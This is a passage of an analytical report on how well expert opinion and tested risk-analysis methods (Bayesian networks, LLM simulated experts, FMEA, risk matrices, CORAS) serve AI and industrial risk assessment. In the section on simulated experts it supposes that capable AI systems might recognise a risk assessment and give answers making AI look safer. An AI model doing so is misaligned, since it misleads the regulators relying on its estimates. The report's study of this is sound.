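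Jackson and Murray were both lead authors, so neither could easily favour their own proposal. The paper describes the weaknesses of Jackson's network, and the concerns it raises about coverage and detail count against Murray's method. These criticisms are more credible because they come from people who had a reason to leave them out. However, having both as lead authors does not protect against a preference that all the authors share. All seven had worked on structured models of AI risk, and someone who thinks a scenario exercise would serve a developer better may not have been invited to a workshop on risk modelling.

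The papers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests, because Murray advised on Koessler and Schuett's review and co-wrote the other three works discussed here. A workshop could produce stronger evidence by having every participant privately rate each of five structures for each of three purposes before any discussion. Each person would give only 15 ratings, and readers could see how many people held each view and whether a method's developers rated it higher than others did.

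### Human panels for the inputs

Murray and colleagues use a human panel to estimate the numbers in their risk models. The panel follows the IDEA protocol, in which experts estimate privately, discuss their answers and estimate again. Experts see a task, such as a hacking exercise, from a benchmark (a standard set of tests). They imagine an AI model that can reliably solve this task but nothing harder, and estimate how likely attackers with access to it would be to complete a particular step of an attack. Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty produces a curve that relates an AI model's abilities to the attackers' chance of success. The modellers can then use the curve to estimate that chance for any AI model tested on the benchmark.

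If a model has 20 inputs, each expert has to make 100 estimates in each of two rounds, and every estimate consists of four numbers. Murray and colleagues reduce the number of estimates by leaving out inputs that AI is unlikely to change much, but one risk model can still take experts up to a month of part-time work.

The panel's answers show that experts can supply the numbers the method needs, but not that another method would have done worse. Murray and colleagues describe their method as "validated through extensive application" to cyberattacks. Repeated use shows that a method is practical, but testing the accuracy of its estimates requires comparing them with real damage, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there are few data for this.

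They ran one small test of their review process. They falsified three of 12 probabilities, along with the reasons given for them, and asked a cybersecurity expert to check all 12. The expert objected to all three false ones. This suggests that a good reviewer can catch planted errors, at least if they are large enough. But the test had only one reviewer, and he would find it much harder to notice a mistake that his whole profession shares.

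Murray and colleagues also justify their choice of a Bayesian network by argument. They considered trees too weak at representing shared causes. They rejected Markov models, which follow a system as it moves from one state to another, partly because these need numbers that people rarely observe. They gave plausible reasons but did not report trying another structure on the same attacks to see whether the results differed. For simplicity, they also left out some of the dependencies that make a network attractive. For example, the model has no link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although they expect easier attacks to attract more people. A plain tree might have produced similar results with less work, and a developer could find out by giving the same estimates to two teams, one using a tree and the other a network.

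### Language models as simulated experts

Few people know both AI and cybercrime well, and those who do may not have a month to spare. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried using a language model in place of the panel. They wrote instructions for five simulated experts, each with a different background, such as leading teams that attack companies' systems to test them. For each question, the language model analyses the benchmark task and what an AI model capable of solving it could do. It then works out a plausible range, checks whether the estimate is too confident or too cautious, and gives a number with reasons. The analysts average the five answers.

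Simulated experts make it possible to repeat an elicitation whenever a new AI model comes out, or to change one assumption and ask every question again. A human panel couldn't do that at a reasonable cost. Workshop participants were concerned about simulated experts because they are new and largely untested, but many wanted to find out whether they could work.

In checks by Murray and colleagues, the simulated experts correctly identified from the descriptions which hacking exercises people had found harder. They predicted that more capable AI models would help attackers more, and their answers changed in the right direction when the attackers or defenders became stronger. When the analysts described the same AI models with two different benchmarks, the estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points.

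The first check compares the answers with a known quantity, the time people took to solve the exercises. The others mainly show that the answers are consistent, but consistent answers can still be wrong. Murray and colleagues also compared the simulated experts with two groups of human experts and found close agreement with only one group. Because the human groups differed, this comparison can't show who was right. In a separate comparison on one risk model, the simulated experts rated AI models with top scores on the hacking benchmark as substantially less useful to attackers than the human experts did.

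A simulated panel's answers can correlate highly with a human panel's and still give a very different estimate of the risk. If a human panel gives three steps probabilities of 0.02, 0.1 and 0.4, and a simulated panel gives them 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, the two sets of answers are perfectly correlated, but the simulated panel's probability for the whole attack is an eighth of the human panel's. That difference matters little for finding the hardest step, but it matters a great deal for checking whether the risk is below a limit.

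Evidence from other fields is mixed. Jackson and colleagues describe work by Capstick and others in which language models supplied useful starting assumptions for statistical models, in tasks such as medical classification. Selby and others also found such assumptions informative, but the assumptions varied between language models and were biased towards subjects common in the training data. A new kind of AI-enabled attack is by definition uncommon in that data, so five simulated experts built on one language model may all have the same gap in knowledge, whatever backgrounds the analysts give them.

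Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity, because the system making the estimates is the same kind of system as those being assessed. A language model might share a blind spot with the AI model it assesses, so that neither reveals a dangerous use. More capable systems might also recognise a risk assessment and give answers that make AI look safer than it is. The problem is less direct in Murray and colleagues' study, where the language model assessed hypothetical AI models rather than itself. It would be much more serious if a developer used its newest model to estimate the risk of releasing that model.

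Jackson and colleagues don't think this rules out simulated experts, but they call for validation and human oversight. They note that policymakers may trust human experts more even when simulated ones are just as accurate. A regulator could reduce the circularity by using language models from several developers and checking whether each gives lower estimates for its own developer's systems. It could also ask human and simulated panels to predict the results of uplift studies, in which novices attempt a task with and without help from an AI model. Neither panel could know the results in advance, so the studies would provide seed questions for both.

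Asking a language model which risk analysis method to use would probably be less informative than asking experts, because its answer would draw heavily on published guidance, much of which repeats the same few sources.

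## Do expert opinions of methods agree with tests of those methods?

To check experts' opinions of methods independently, researchers have to give people a case to analyse and measure the results. Few researchers have done this for catastrophic risks, so most of the evidence comes from chemical safety analysts, hospital staff and computer security students.

### Seven analyses of one ammonia store

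Between 1988 and 1990, 11 teams from several European countries analysed the same chemical plant, which an entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, describes as an ammonia store. The Commission's Joint Research Centre coordinated the exercise, and Aniello Amendola and colleagues wrote it up. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the teams' final results differed greatly and that the organisers could not analyse the reasons in enough detail.

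The ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, tried to find those reasons. Seven teams from safety agencies, consultancies, research institutes and a university analysed an ammonia storage site with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and loading points for ships and trucks. The teams had the same documents, visited the site once and could question the staff, but each used its own methods.

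The project's final report, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002), states that the teams' first estimates of how often particular accidents would happen differed by factors of up to 25,000. Some of the differences arose because the teams had analysed lengths of one pipe ranging from 10 metres to 1,000 metres, and because some teams had assumed that part-time equipment ran all year. The organisers then set common values for the lengths, hours of use and numbers of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

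| Accident | Highest estimate divided by lowest, at first | After the teams agreed on basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Rupture of a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Rupture of a 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank | 6,800 | 44 |
| Failure of the ship loading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Failure of the truck loading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Rupture of a truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

Lauridsen and colleagues say that the recalculation generally reduced the spread to a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck loading arm. Their figures show another exception, the truck's tank, where the spread grew because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

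The truck loading arm illustrates a problem with detailed models. One team divided the failure into four causes but could find data for only one. It guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. Without that team's estimate, the highest would have been 40 times the lowest. Nobody knows the true rate, so the team may still have been right that the other causes matter.

The remaining differences came largely from the analysts' choices. They used different databases of equipment failures, or took different numbers from the same database. Some included causes of failure that others left out, and some adjusted the numbers for corrosion and vibration. They also disagreed about what they were estimating. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some teams assumed that all the ammonia escaped at once, others assumed that the outer concrete wall still held it,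 and one assumed that 40% of the roof broke. Their estimates of how far the gas would spread at a concentration that would kill about 1% of people in half an hour ranged from 250 metres to nearly 4.8 kilometres.

A single team's stated uncertainty may not reveal this problem. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which individual teams' error ranges were much narrower than the spread between their estimates. A regulator who commissions one analysis could therefore receive a narrow range that a second team would contradict.

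Rae and colleagues point out that large differences between teams' results are strong evidence against accuracy. They conclude that quantitative risk assessment is not accurate in the real world. They still believe that it probably helps people design safer systems when done well, but they admit that they cannot show this.

Critics' opinions need checking too. Rae and colleagues traced one published claim, that fault trees often underestimate risk by many orders of magnitude, to a hypothetical assertion in an earlier work.

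### Which purposes survived the spread?

The National Academies committee and the AI risk modellers at Jackson's workshop expected relative risks to be more reliable than absolute ones. The ammonia exercise partly supports this expectation. In the recalculated figures, all six teams that estimated probabilities ranked failure of the ship loading arm as the most likely of 11 accidents. Four of the six ranked rupture of a truck's tank as the least likely, but one ranked it fourth.

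The seventh team counted how many independent failures each accident would require. Failure of the ship loading arm required more than three, so the method ranked it among the least likely accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues say the reversal occurred because the method ignores how strong each barrier is. If four weak barriers each fail half the time, all four fail about 6% of the time, whereas one strong barrier might fail 0.1% of the time. The other six teams shared a general approach and some of their data, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems.

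Finding the main hazards seemed easier. The teams used many techniques, including checklists, diagrams similar to fault trees, and HAZOP, in which analysts ask what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature deviated from its normal value. Their lists of hazards differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important accidents. This supports the view that several methods can find known hazards at a familiar kind of plant. It doesn't show that any of them can find an unforeseen hazard, because comparing the teams' lists could not reveal an accident that all seven missed.

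The teams also agreed that the plant failed one regulatory limit, which concerned how many people a single accident might kill at a frequency of once in 100,000 years. The six teams that calculated this number gave answers from 20 to 2,000, all above the Dutch limit of 10. However, the organisers had invented an unusually dense population around the plant. If the limit had been 100, the teams would have disagreed about whether the plant passed.

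Planners drawing a boundary on a map would have had more trouble. One team estimated that the zone where a resident's annual risk of death exceeded one in 100,000 had an average radius of 125 metres, while another team estimated 1,310 metres. The second zone covers about 110 times as much land.

### Two hospital teams and the same antibiotics

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) came from engineering, and several patient safety agencies have endorsed it for hospitals. A team maps a process, lists the ways it could fail, and scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and how hard it would be to detect. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide what to fix first. Although FMEA is widely used, the few studies of its reliability and validity in healthcare have had disappointing results (Dean Franklin, Shebl and Barber,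 2012, *Failure mode and effects analysis too little for too much?*).

In 2009, two teams from hospitals in the same National Health Service trust separately analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams divided the process into the same five main steps. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams' scores also differed markedly, so the hospitals would have prioritised different failures.

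The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Suppose there are $N$ failures, all equally easy to find, and the teams worked independently. The second team should then have found the same share of the first team's list as of all failures, so $17/50 = 50/N$ and

$$N = \frac{50 \times 50}{17} \approx 147.$$

Together, the two lists contained 83 different failures, which would leave about 64 that neither team found. The true number is probably higher if some failures are more obvious than others, because both teams will tend to find the obvious ones. It could be lower if some failures were counted twice because the teams described them differently. One pair of teams is too few for a reliable estimate, but the result suggests that a hospital shouldn't treat one team's list as complete.

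In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) then compared the teams' results with what happened on the wards. One of the researchers watched staff at work for two weeks and found the same main steps that the teams had mapped. The trust's database had 22 relevant incidents over three years, and the teams had anticipated the type of failure in 13 of them. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of failure in the reports.

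The teams' scores didn't match the reports well either. They gave most failures severity scores of 5 to 7 out of 10, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents recorded minor harm or none. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst effects, while the staff had seen the actual ones. They found no statistically significant correlation between the two sets of scores, but the reported correlation for probability was 0.77, which is high, so the study may have had too few failures to compare. An incident database is also an imperfect standard because staff don't report everything.

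Shebl and colleagues also asked 56 healthcare professionals to review the results. Three consultants replied, each with a different opinion of the analysis. One questioned the evidence behind the scoring scales. Another said that the teams had missed important failures, such as those in checking for allergies, and disagreed with some of the scores. The third was satisfied.

FMEA therefore worked well for describing a process but badly for deciding what to fix first. People who praise the discussion it prompts and people who criticise its scores may both be right.

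### Scores and risk matrices

Some flaws in a method can be found without an experiment. Shebl and colleagues object to multiplying the scores in FMEA because the scales are ordinal, so they show only the order of the categories. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose failure A has a severity of 2 and a probability of 6, failure B has 4 for both, and they are equally hard to detect. Multiplying severity by probability gives 12 for A and 16 for B, so B ranks first. Now suppose the team relabels the second severity category "3" and leaves the fourth as "4". The categories stay in the same order, but A's product rises to 18 and A ranks first, so the ranking depends on labels the team could have chosen differently.

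In 2008, the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that a risk matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. For example, a matrix might have likelihood bands of 0.2% to 1% and 1% to 5% a year, and both events below might fall in an impact band of $10 million to $100 million.

| Event | Likelihood in a year | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing attack on the grid | 0.9% | $90 million | $810,000 | Lower |
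| Storm damage | 1.1% | $11 million | $121,000 | Higher |

The storm gets the higher position, although the expected loss from phishing is nearly seven times as large. Changing the colours can't fix this unless the designer gives a less likely event a higher rating than a more likely one with the same impact. Narrower bands make the possible error smaller but don't remove it.

Risk matrices do worst when the likely events are mild and the severe ones are rare, which is common among disasters. Suppose likelihood and impact each run from 0 to 1, anything above 0.5 counts as high, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every risk. A risk with a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15 has one high value, so the matrix rates it medium. A risk with values of 0.4 and 0.35 has no high value, so the matrix rates it low. But the expected loss is 0.09 for the first risk and 0.14 for the second, so the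 matrix ranks them in the wrong order. It does the same for every pair of one medium and one low risk in this example, so ranking those pairs at random would be more accurate.

People who defend matrices usually say that matrices help with communication. Koessler and Schuett, for example, strongly recommended them to AI companies but warned that the rankings could mislead. Kutej and Rass found that qualitative and graphical methods help people interpret uncertainty and communicate it openly, although this finding covers whole families of methods, not just matrices. Cox's argument doesn't refute this defence, because a matrix that ranks two risks wrongly can still help a minister and an engineer discuss them.

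The defence can be tested, and the ammonia exercise gives a reason to doubt it. Lauridsen and colleagues found that experts on different teams meant different things by "likely event" and "catastrophic event", and warned about using such labels with the public. Printing the numerical bands on the matrix would help. A proper test would show some readers a matrix and others a plain list of likelihoods and losses, then ask both groups which risk is larger and how sure they are.

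In the same exercise, most teams used matrices to decide which accidents to analyse further. They typically dropped those in the lowest impact category, and they all kept the most important accidents. A matrix may therefore be good enough for a first screening even where it would be a poor way to divide a budget.

### Security methods that users liked

Two experiments on computer security measured both how well people did with a method and what they thought of it. Both included CORAS, in which analysts draw diagrams of threats and their consequences. The researchers measured opinion with questionnaires based on the Technology Acceptance Model, which covers whether people find a method easy to use, find it useful and intend to use it.

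Labunets, Massacci and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Comparison of Two Risk-Based Security Methods*, had 28 master's students use CORAS and SREP, a text-based method. The students found threats more effectively with CORAS but did slightly better with SREP at working out security requirements. They preferred CORAS overall and were more inclined to use it again, so their preference matched their performance on threats but not on requirements.

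The group's next experiment, *An experiment on comparing textual vs visual industrial methods* (2014), compared CORAS with SecRAM, a text-based method that the air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL uses. Twenty-nine master's students applied both methods to a smart power grid. The researchers counted the specific threats and security controls that the students identified. They found no difference in effectiveness, but the students preferred CORAS.

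The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference. If the researchers simply counted which method did better for each of the 29 students, CORAS would need to win at least 21 times for a statistically significant result. Even if it really did work better for 60% of students, it would win that often only about 12% of the time. Tests that use the size of each difference can be more sensitive, but "no difference" here is best read as "no large difference".

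Using students has advantages. They haven't spent years with one method, so habit affects their opinions less, and researchers can give them all the same training and case. But they can't draw on experience to make up for what a method leaves out. A grid engineer might find the same threats with either method because she already knows most of them. She might also care more than a student about whether her managers can understand the result.

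Professionals may prefer or understand different things than students do. *Model comprehension for security risk assessment* describes an online experiment by the same group, in which 61 professionals with an average of nine years' work experience read finished risk assessments and answered questions about them. They gave more complete and more accurate answers from tables than from diagrams, although text labels made the diagrams easier to understand. Reading an assessment is a different task from producing one, so this doesn't contradict the student experiments. But it does mean that the diagrams an analyst enjoys drawing may not suit the people who have to read them.

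Other features of a method may matter more than whether it uses diagrams. Labunets found, in a doctoral thesis where industry experts judged the quality of results, that catalogues of threats and controls can affect both how well people perform with a method and how useful they consider it. Diagrams can make a method seem easier but also less useful. A regulator who asked only whether people like a method could not separate their opinions of its ease from their opinions of its usefulness.

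### Interview questions against popular questions

The Forecasting Research Institute tested a method called conditional trees on AI risk. The method produces forecasting questions whose answers should change people's minds about a larger question. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and then to name events that would significantly change that estimate. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the outcome.

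Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public platforms. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions that will resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative ($p = .025$). Among questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, they were on average 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

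The measure of informativeness is the value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects an answer to change her estimate. A simple version is

$$q\,|u_1 - u| + (1 - q)\,|u_0 - u|,$$

where $u$ is her current probability of extinction, $q$ is the probability that the event happens, and $u_1$ and $u_0$ are her probabilities of extinction if it does and doesn't happen. Suppose she puts extinction at 1%. One event has a 10% chance of happening and would raise her estimate to 5.5%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 0.5% if the event doesn't happen. The expected change is $0.1 \times 4.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ percentage points. A more alarming event would raise her estimate to 20% but has only a 1% chance of happening, so the expected change is about 0.4 points. The less alarming event makes the better question.

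Every number in this calculation is a forecast. Nobody has yet seen whether the events happen, whether the forecasters change their minds as they predicted, or whether doing so makes them more accurate. The study therefore shows that eight people expected to learn more from the interview questions. This is a better test than asking whether they liked the questions, because they had to commit to specific probabilities before McCaslin and colleagues had developed the version of the measure used for the comparison. But it is still partly a test of opinion. The researchers suggest checking in 2030, when the first questions resolve, whether forecasters update as they expected.

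The result also depends on who does the forecasting. The eight superforecasters were relatively sceptical about extinction and valued questions about concrete harms. The specialists were highly concerned about extinction and were more interested in whether developers had aligned AI systems with human intentions. McCaslin and colleagues caution that their samples are too small for confident claims about this difference.

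Popularity did not predict informativeness well in this study, but the popular questions were a weak baseline. People often forecast a question because the event matters in itself, and the platforms weren't trying to find questions that would change anyone's view of extinction. Researchers could run a stricter test by asking the same specialists to write informative questions without the labor-intensive interviews. If those questions were nearly as informative, most of the benefit would come from asking for informative questions rather than from conditional trees.

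### Does popularity track performance?

Only the two security experiments measured opinion and performance in the same people, and they suggest that a method's popularity is a weak guide to its performance. Users may prefer a method that helps them with one task, or one that doesn't measurably help them at all. Their preference is better evidence that they will keep using a method than that it works. The evidence that FMEA and risk matrices are popular is mostly that organisations use or recommend them, which is an even cruder measure of opinion. A hospital may run an FMEA because a safety agency endorses it, whatever the staff think.

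Researchers have tested reliability more directly than any other part of a suitability claim. They have tested coverage only against other teams' lists or a small number of reported incidents, and have done very little to test accuracy for rare accidents. None of these studies measured whether a method led to better decisions, which is what a regulator most needs to know, and none compared fault trees with STPA or scenario exercises for a catastrophic risk.

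The benchmark exercises also can't show which method is best, because each team in the ammonia exercise chose its own methods. Assigning methods at random would solve this, but would need many more than seven teams.

Experimenters who already collect data on both preferences and performance could compare the two for individuals as well as on average. Even if two methods perform equally well overall, students might have done better with the one they preferred, whether that was CORAS or the text-based method. If so, a regulator would have a good reason to let each team choose its own method.

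## How much should agreement among experts count?

If nineteen of twenty specialists tell a regulator that event trees suit grid operators, the regulator has to ask whether any of them has had a chance to learn which methods work. It also has to ask how much independent evidence the nineteen opinions provide, since people who had the same teachers and textbook may just be repeating the textbook.

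### Who can learn to judge a method?

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein studied professionals whose intuitions were remarkably good. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must be able to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some can detect a serious infection before the blood test comes back positive, and the infant's condition soon shows whether they were right. Experts who make long-term political forecasts don't meet them, and in a study by Philip Tetlock they did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

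Consider an analyst who has drawn event trees of major blackouts for fifteen years and has almost never seen one tested. Suppose her trees told twenty operators that their annual risk was one in 100,000 when it was really one in 1,000. The chance that none of them has a major blackout in the next ten years is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82,$$

if the operators' risks are independent. She will probably see a perfect record from a method that is wrong by a factor of 100.

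Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Client satisfaction can mislead an analyst in a milder way, because clients like a clear, confidently presented tree whether or not it is accurate.

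Kahneman and Klein call skill in some parts of a job but not others "fractionated expertise", and think it is typical of professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The analyst likewise has good grounds for judging how much work an event tree takes, but not for judging how accurate it is. Her confidence is little help in identifying which of her opinions is well grounded, because people can feel just as sure of a judgement that doesn't come from skill.

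These conditions apply to intuition, but some opinions about methods rest on arguments that anyone can check. Tony Cox, for example, didn't need feedback from disasters to show that a risk matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. A regulator should therefore care about an expert's track record mainly when the expert's reason amounts to "in my experience, it works".

### Is there expertise in estimating safety risk?

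In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) ask whether anyone is an expert at estimating the risk of major accidents. They consider three advantages an expert might have: private information, an understanding of causes, and a general talent for forecasting.

Private information helps little when there are few past accidents to know about. Even insurance underwriters did only slightly better than lay people at estimating the kind of mortality figures they used at work. A general talent for forecasting may exist, but the best evidence for it comes from superforecasters, who worked mostly on political news and may just have known more about politics. Studies comparing experts with lay people are also weak. Rowe and Wright reviewed eight and found that none measured the accuracy of anyone's risk estimates.

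Rae and Alexander find the second advantage plausible. An engineer who understands how a structure carries its load can predict what happens when someone removes a beam. This advantage is greatest when a problem involves a few physical laws from one field, and smallest when nobody is sure what the model should include. A national blackout that begins with an AI-written email is close to the second kind of problem.

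They conclude that analysts should ask experts to describe the causes of a risk, the existing safeguards and the quality of the evidence, rather than use them to measure the risk. Planners should give real weight to experts' agreement about a causal mechanism and trust any prediction less when experts disagree.

The argument shows only that nobody has demonstrated the experts' superiority, not that they have none. The scores from seed questions do suggest that some experts are better calibrated than others within their own field. But the distinction between mechanisms and forecasts applies well to opinions about methods. "An event tree can't include a starting event that nobody thought of" describes how the method works, and any specialist can explain why it is true. "Event trees lead operators to better decisions than scenario exercises do" predicts the result of a comparison that nobody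 has made. Nineteen votes are therefore much stronger evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### Method, hazard and AI

A claim that event trees suit the analysis of AI-written phishing depends on three subjects that few people know equally well.

| Part of the claim | Who has grounds to judge it |
|---|---|
| Four engineers can draw a usable tree in two days | People who have drawn event trees |
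| The operator's records can supply numbers for the branches | Grid engineers |
| The attack won't have changed much before the analysis is finished | People who study AI and its misuse |

Suppose a panel has four people from each of the three groups, and all twelve endorse the claim. On each part, only four of them are relying on their own expertise, and the other eight are taking their word for it or guessing. If each group has an 80% chance of being right about its own part, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three parts are true is $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, which the regulator could not tell from the panel's unanimity.

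A regulator can avoid the problem by asking each group about its own part and publishing the answers separately. The 2026 workshop on AI risk models included experts from several fields, but its account doesn't show which field supported which view.

### How many independent experts?

Experts who make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much less. Suppose $n$ experts estimate a quantity, their errors all have variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair of errors has correlation $r$. The variance of the error in their average is

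$$\frac{\sigma^2\,[1 + (n-1)r]}{n}.$$

With $k$ independent experts it would be $\sigma^2/k$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts:

$$k = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}.$$

Twenty people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as $20/6.7$, or about three.

| Experts | $r = 0.1$ | $r = 0.3$ | $r = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

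However many people join, the effective number never exceeds $1/r$. A regulator with twenty such experts would gain almost nothing by inviting 980 more.

Real forecasts can be highly correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) cites an average correlation of 0.60 among 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, and correlations of 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures can't be used directly as $r$ in the formula, because they compare forecasts rather than errors, and two excellent forecasters will agree because both are close to the truth. Nobody appears to have measured either correlation for opinions about risk analysis methods, and the correlation between errors would be hard to measure without test results to reveal them, so the 0.3 above is only an illustration.

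Bayes' rule shows how much the correlation matters. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that event trees are the better method for comparing safeguards. Each expert endorses them with probability 0.6 if they are better and 0.4 if they aren't, so one endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5. If twenty experts all endorse them, the odds become

$$1.5^{20} \approx 3{,}300 \text{ to } 1 \quad \text{if the experts are independent},$$

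$$1.5^{3} \approx 3.4 \text{ to } 1 \quad \text{if they count as three}.$$

The regulator would be 99.97% sure in the first case and 77% sure in the second.

The second figure is approximate because Clemen and Winkler's formula is for averaging numbers, and these experts answered yes or no. The effect of shared information also depends on how the experts came to share it. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all twenty are repeating one textbook, which is as reliable as a single expert, and a 70% chance that they formed their opinions independently. The correlation between any two verdicts is again 0.3. Twenty independent experts, each with a 60% chance of endorsing the better method, would almost never be unanimous, so if all twenty agree, they are almost certainly repeating the textbook. Their agreement then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the regulator should be 60% sure.

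A split of 13 to 7 would be better evidence in this example. It would prove that the experts weren't all repeating the textbook, and the majority of six would multiply the odds by $1.5^6 \approx 11$, making the regulator 92% sure. Real experts rarely just copy, so the effect will usually be weaker. Still, when experts all give the same answer to a hard question, it is worth checking whether they got it from the same source.

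### Where the agreement comes from

Broomell and Budescu's model treats each expert's opinion as a weighted sum of cues, plus some random error. Correlation between the cues is central to how much experts agree. Two engineers who read different reports may still reach the same verdict if both reports draw on the same accident database. Shared training adds to the agreement by teaching people to give the same cues the same weight. Rae and Alexander mention evidence that experts may structure a problem around the numbers that already exist and leave out what is hard to quantify. A whole profession could share that habit, and averaging its members' opinions wouldn't correct it, because when everyone errs in the same direction, the average is no better than one person picked at random.

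Loyalty and money can have the same effect. The author of a handbook on event trees has a reputation to protect, and a consultancy that sells event-tree software loses business if the regulator chooses scenario exercises. An AI developer may prefer whichever method requires it to disclose the least. But excluding everyone with a stake in the choice would exclude many of the people with the most experience.

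AI Impacts' *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* is unusually open about the potential bias in its experts' views. The interviewers approached researchers they knew or knew of, and expected substantial bias from both this selection and people's willingness to take part. Everyone they interviewed was concerned about AI risk and spent at least some of their working time trying to reduce it. The paper points out that this makes them experts on the evidence but also gives them an incentive to see it as stronger than it is. It advises readers to treat the interviews as evidence for the claims about AI risk rather than as an unbiased review.

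Selection of who gets consulted can produce agreement even if all the experts are honest and have no financial interest. Suppose half of the engineers who try event trees like them. If 90% of those who like them keep using them, and only 20% of the others do, then 82% of current users will be in favour. A regulator who invites only current users should expect about four in five to recommend event trees, however many are invited, although opinion among everyone who has tried them is evenly divided.

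Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made a similar complaint about a whole field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that existential risk studies had developed around a small and unrepresentative group whose moral views influenced which risks and methods researchers took seriously, and they called for more varied participants and more democratic decisions. Defenders reply that nobody needs unusual moral views to want to prevent the death of everyone alive, and they can add that the similarity of a group's members doesn't refute its arguments. Both replies are fair, but the members still aren't independent of one another, so the number who accept an argument adds little to the case for it, and the argument should be judged on its merits.

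### Making agreement more informative

Adding people who use rival methods is probably the most effective remedy for correlated errors. Suppose a panel has ten event-tree specialists and ten STPA specialists, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between the groups. The twenty then count as about 5.4 independent experts, compared with about three if they all came from one group. Five specialists from each of four such groups would count as about nine.

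The newcomers can even be somewhat less skilled. Broomell and Budescu describe a formula by Robin Hogarth for the correlation between a panel's average and the truth,

$$\frac{v\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1 + (n-1)r}},$$

where $v$ is the average correlation between one member's estimates and the truth, and $r$ here is the average correlation between two members' estimates. Four people with $v = 0.5$ and $r = 0.8$ reach 0.54. Four slightly worse people, with $v = 0.45$ and $r = 0.4$, reach 0.61.

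If panellists declare their interests, readers can compare the answers of those who would gain from a method with the answers of those who wouldn't. If both groups praise event trees, commercial interest is a less likely explanation for their agreement. The declarations should list the methods that each panellist developed, teaches or sells.

Panellists should also write down their reasons before they meet, because after a discussion it is impossible to tell who thought of what. If twelve people independently mention the same failed analysis, the organiser has twelve reports of one observation. Discussion is still useful once the reasons are written down. Rae and Alexander cite research in which groups tended to adopt the majority's opinion on pure matters of judgement, but a minority had a better chance of prevailing when it could show that its answer was correct. Some questions about methods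 can be answered this way. For example, one person who can draw an attack that doesn't fit the event tree should be able to persuade eleven who thought every attack would fit.

Klein's premortem makes it easier for doubters to speak up. A team imagines that its plan has failed badly. Everyone spends two minutes writing down why, then reads out their reasons in turn, starting with the leader. A panel about to recommend event trees could imagine that an operator used an event tree, bought the wrong safeguard and lost power for a week.

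The final report should state each dissenter's field and give their reasons in their own words. A 17-to-3 vote is less decisive if the three dissenters are the only panelists who study AI.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. Its 22 participants were split evenly between people sceptical of AI risk and people concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject specialists. The concerned participants were all specialists, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the participants read, made forecasts and debated online and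 by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

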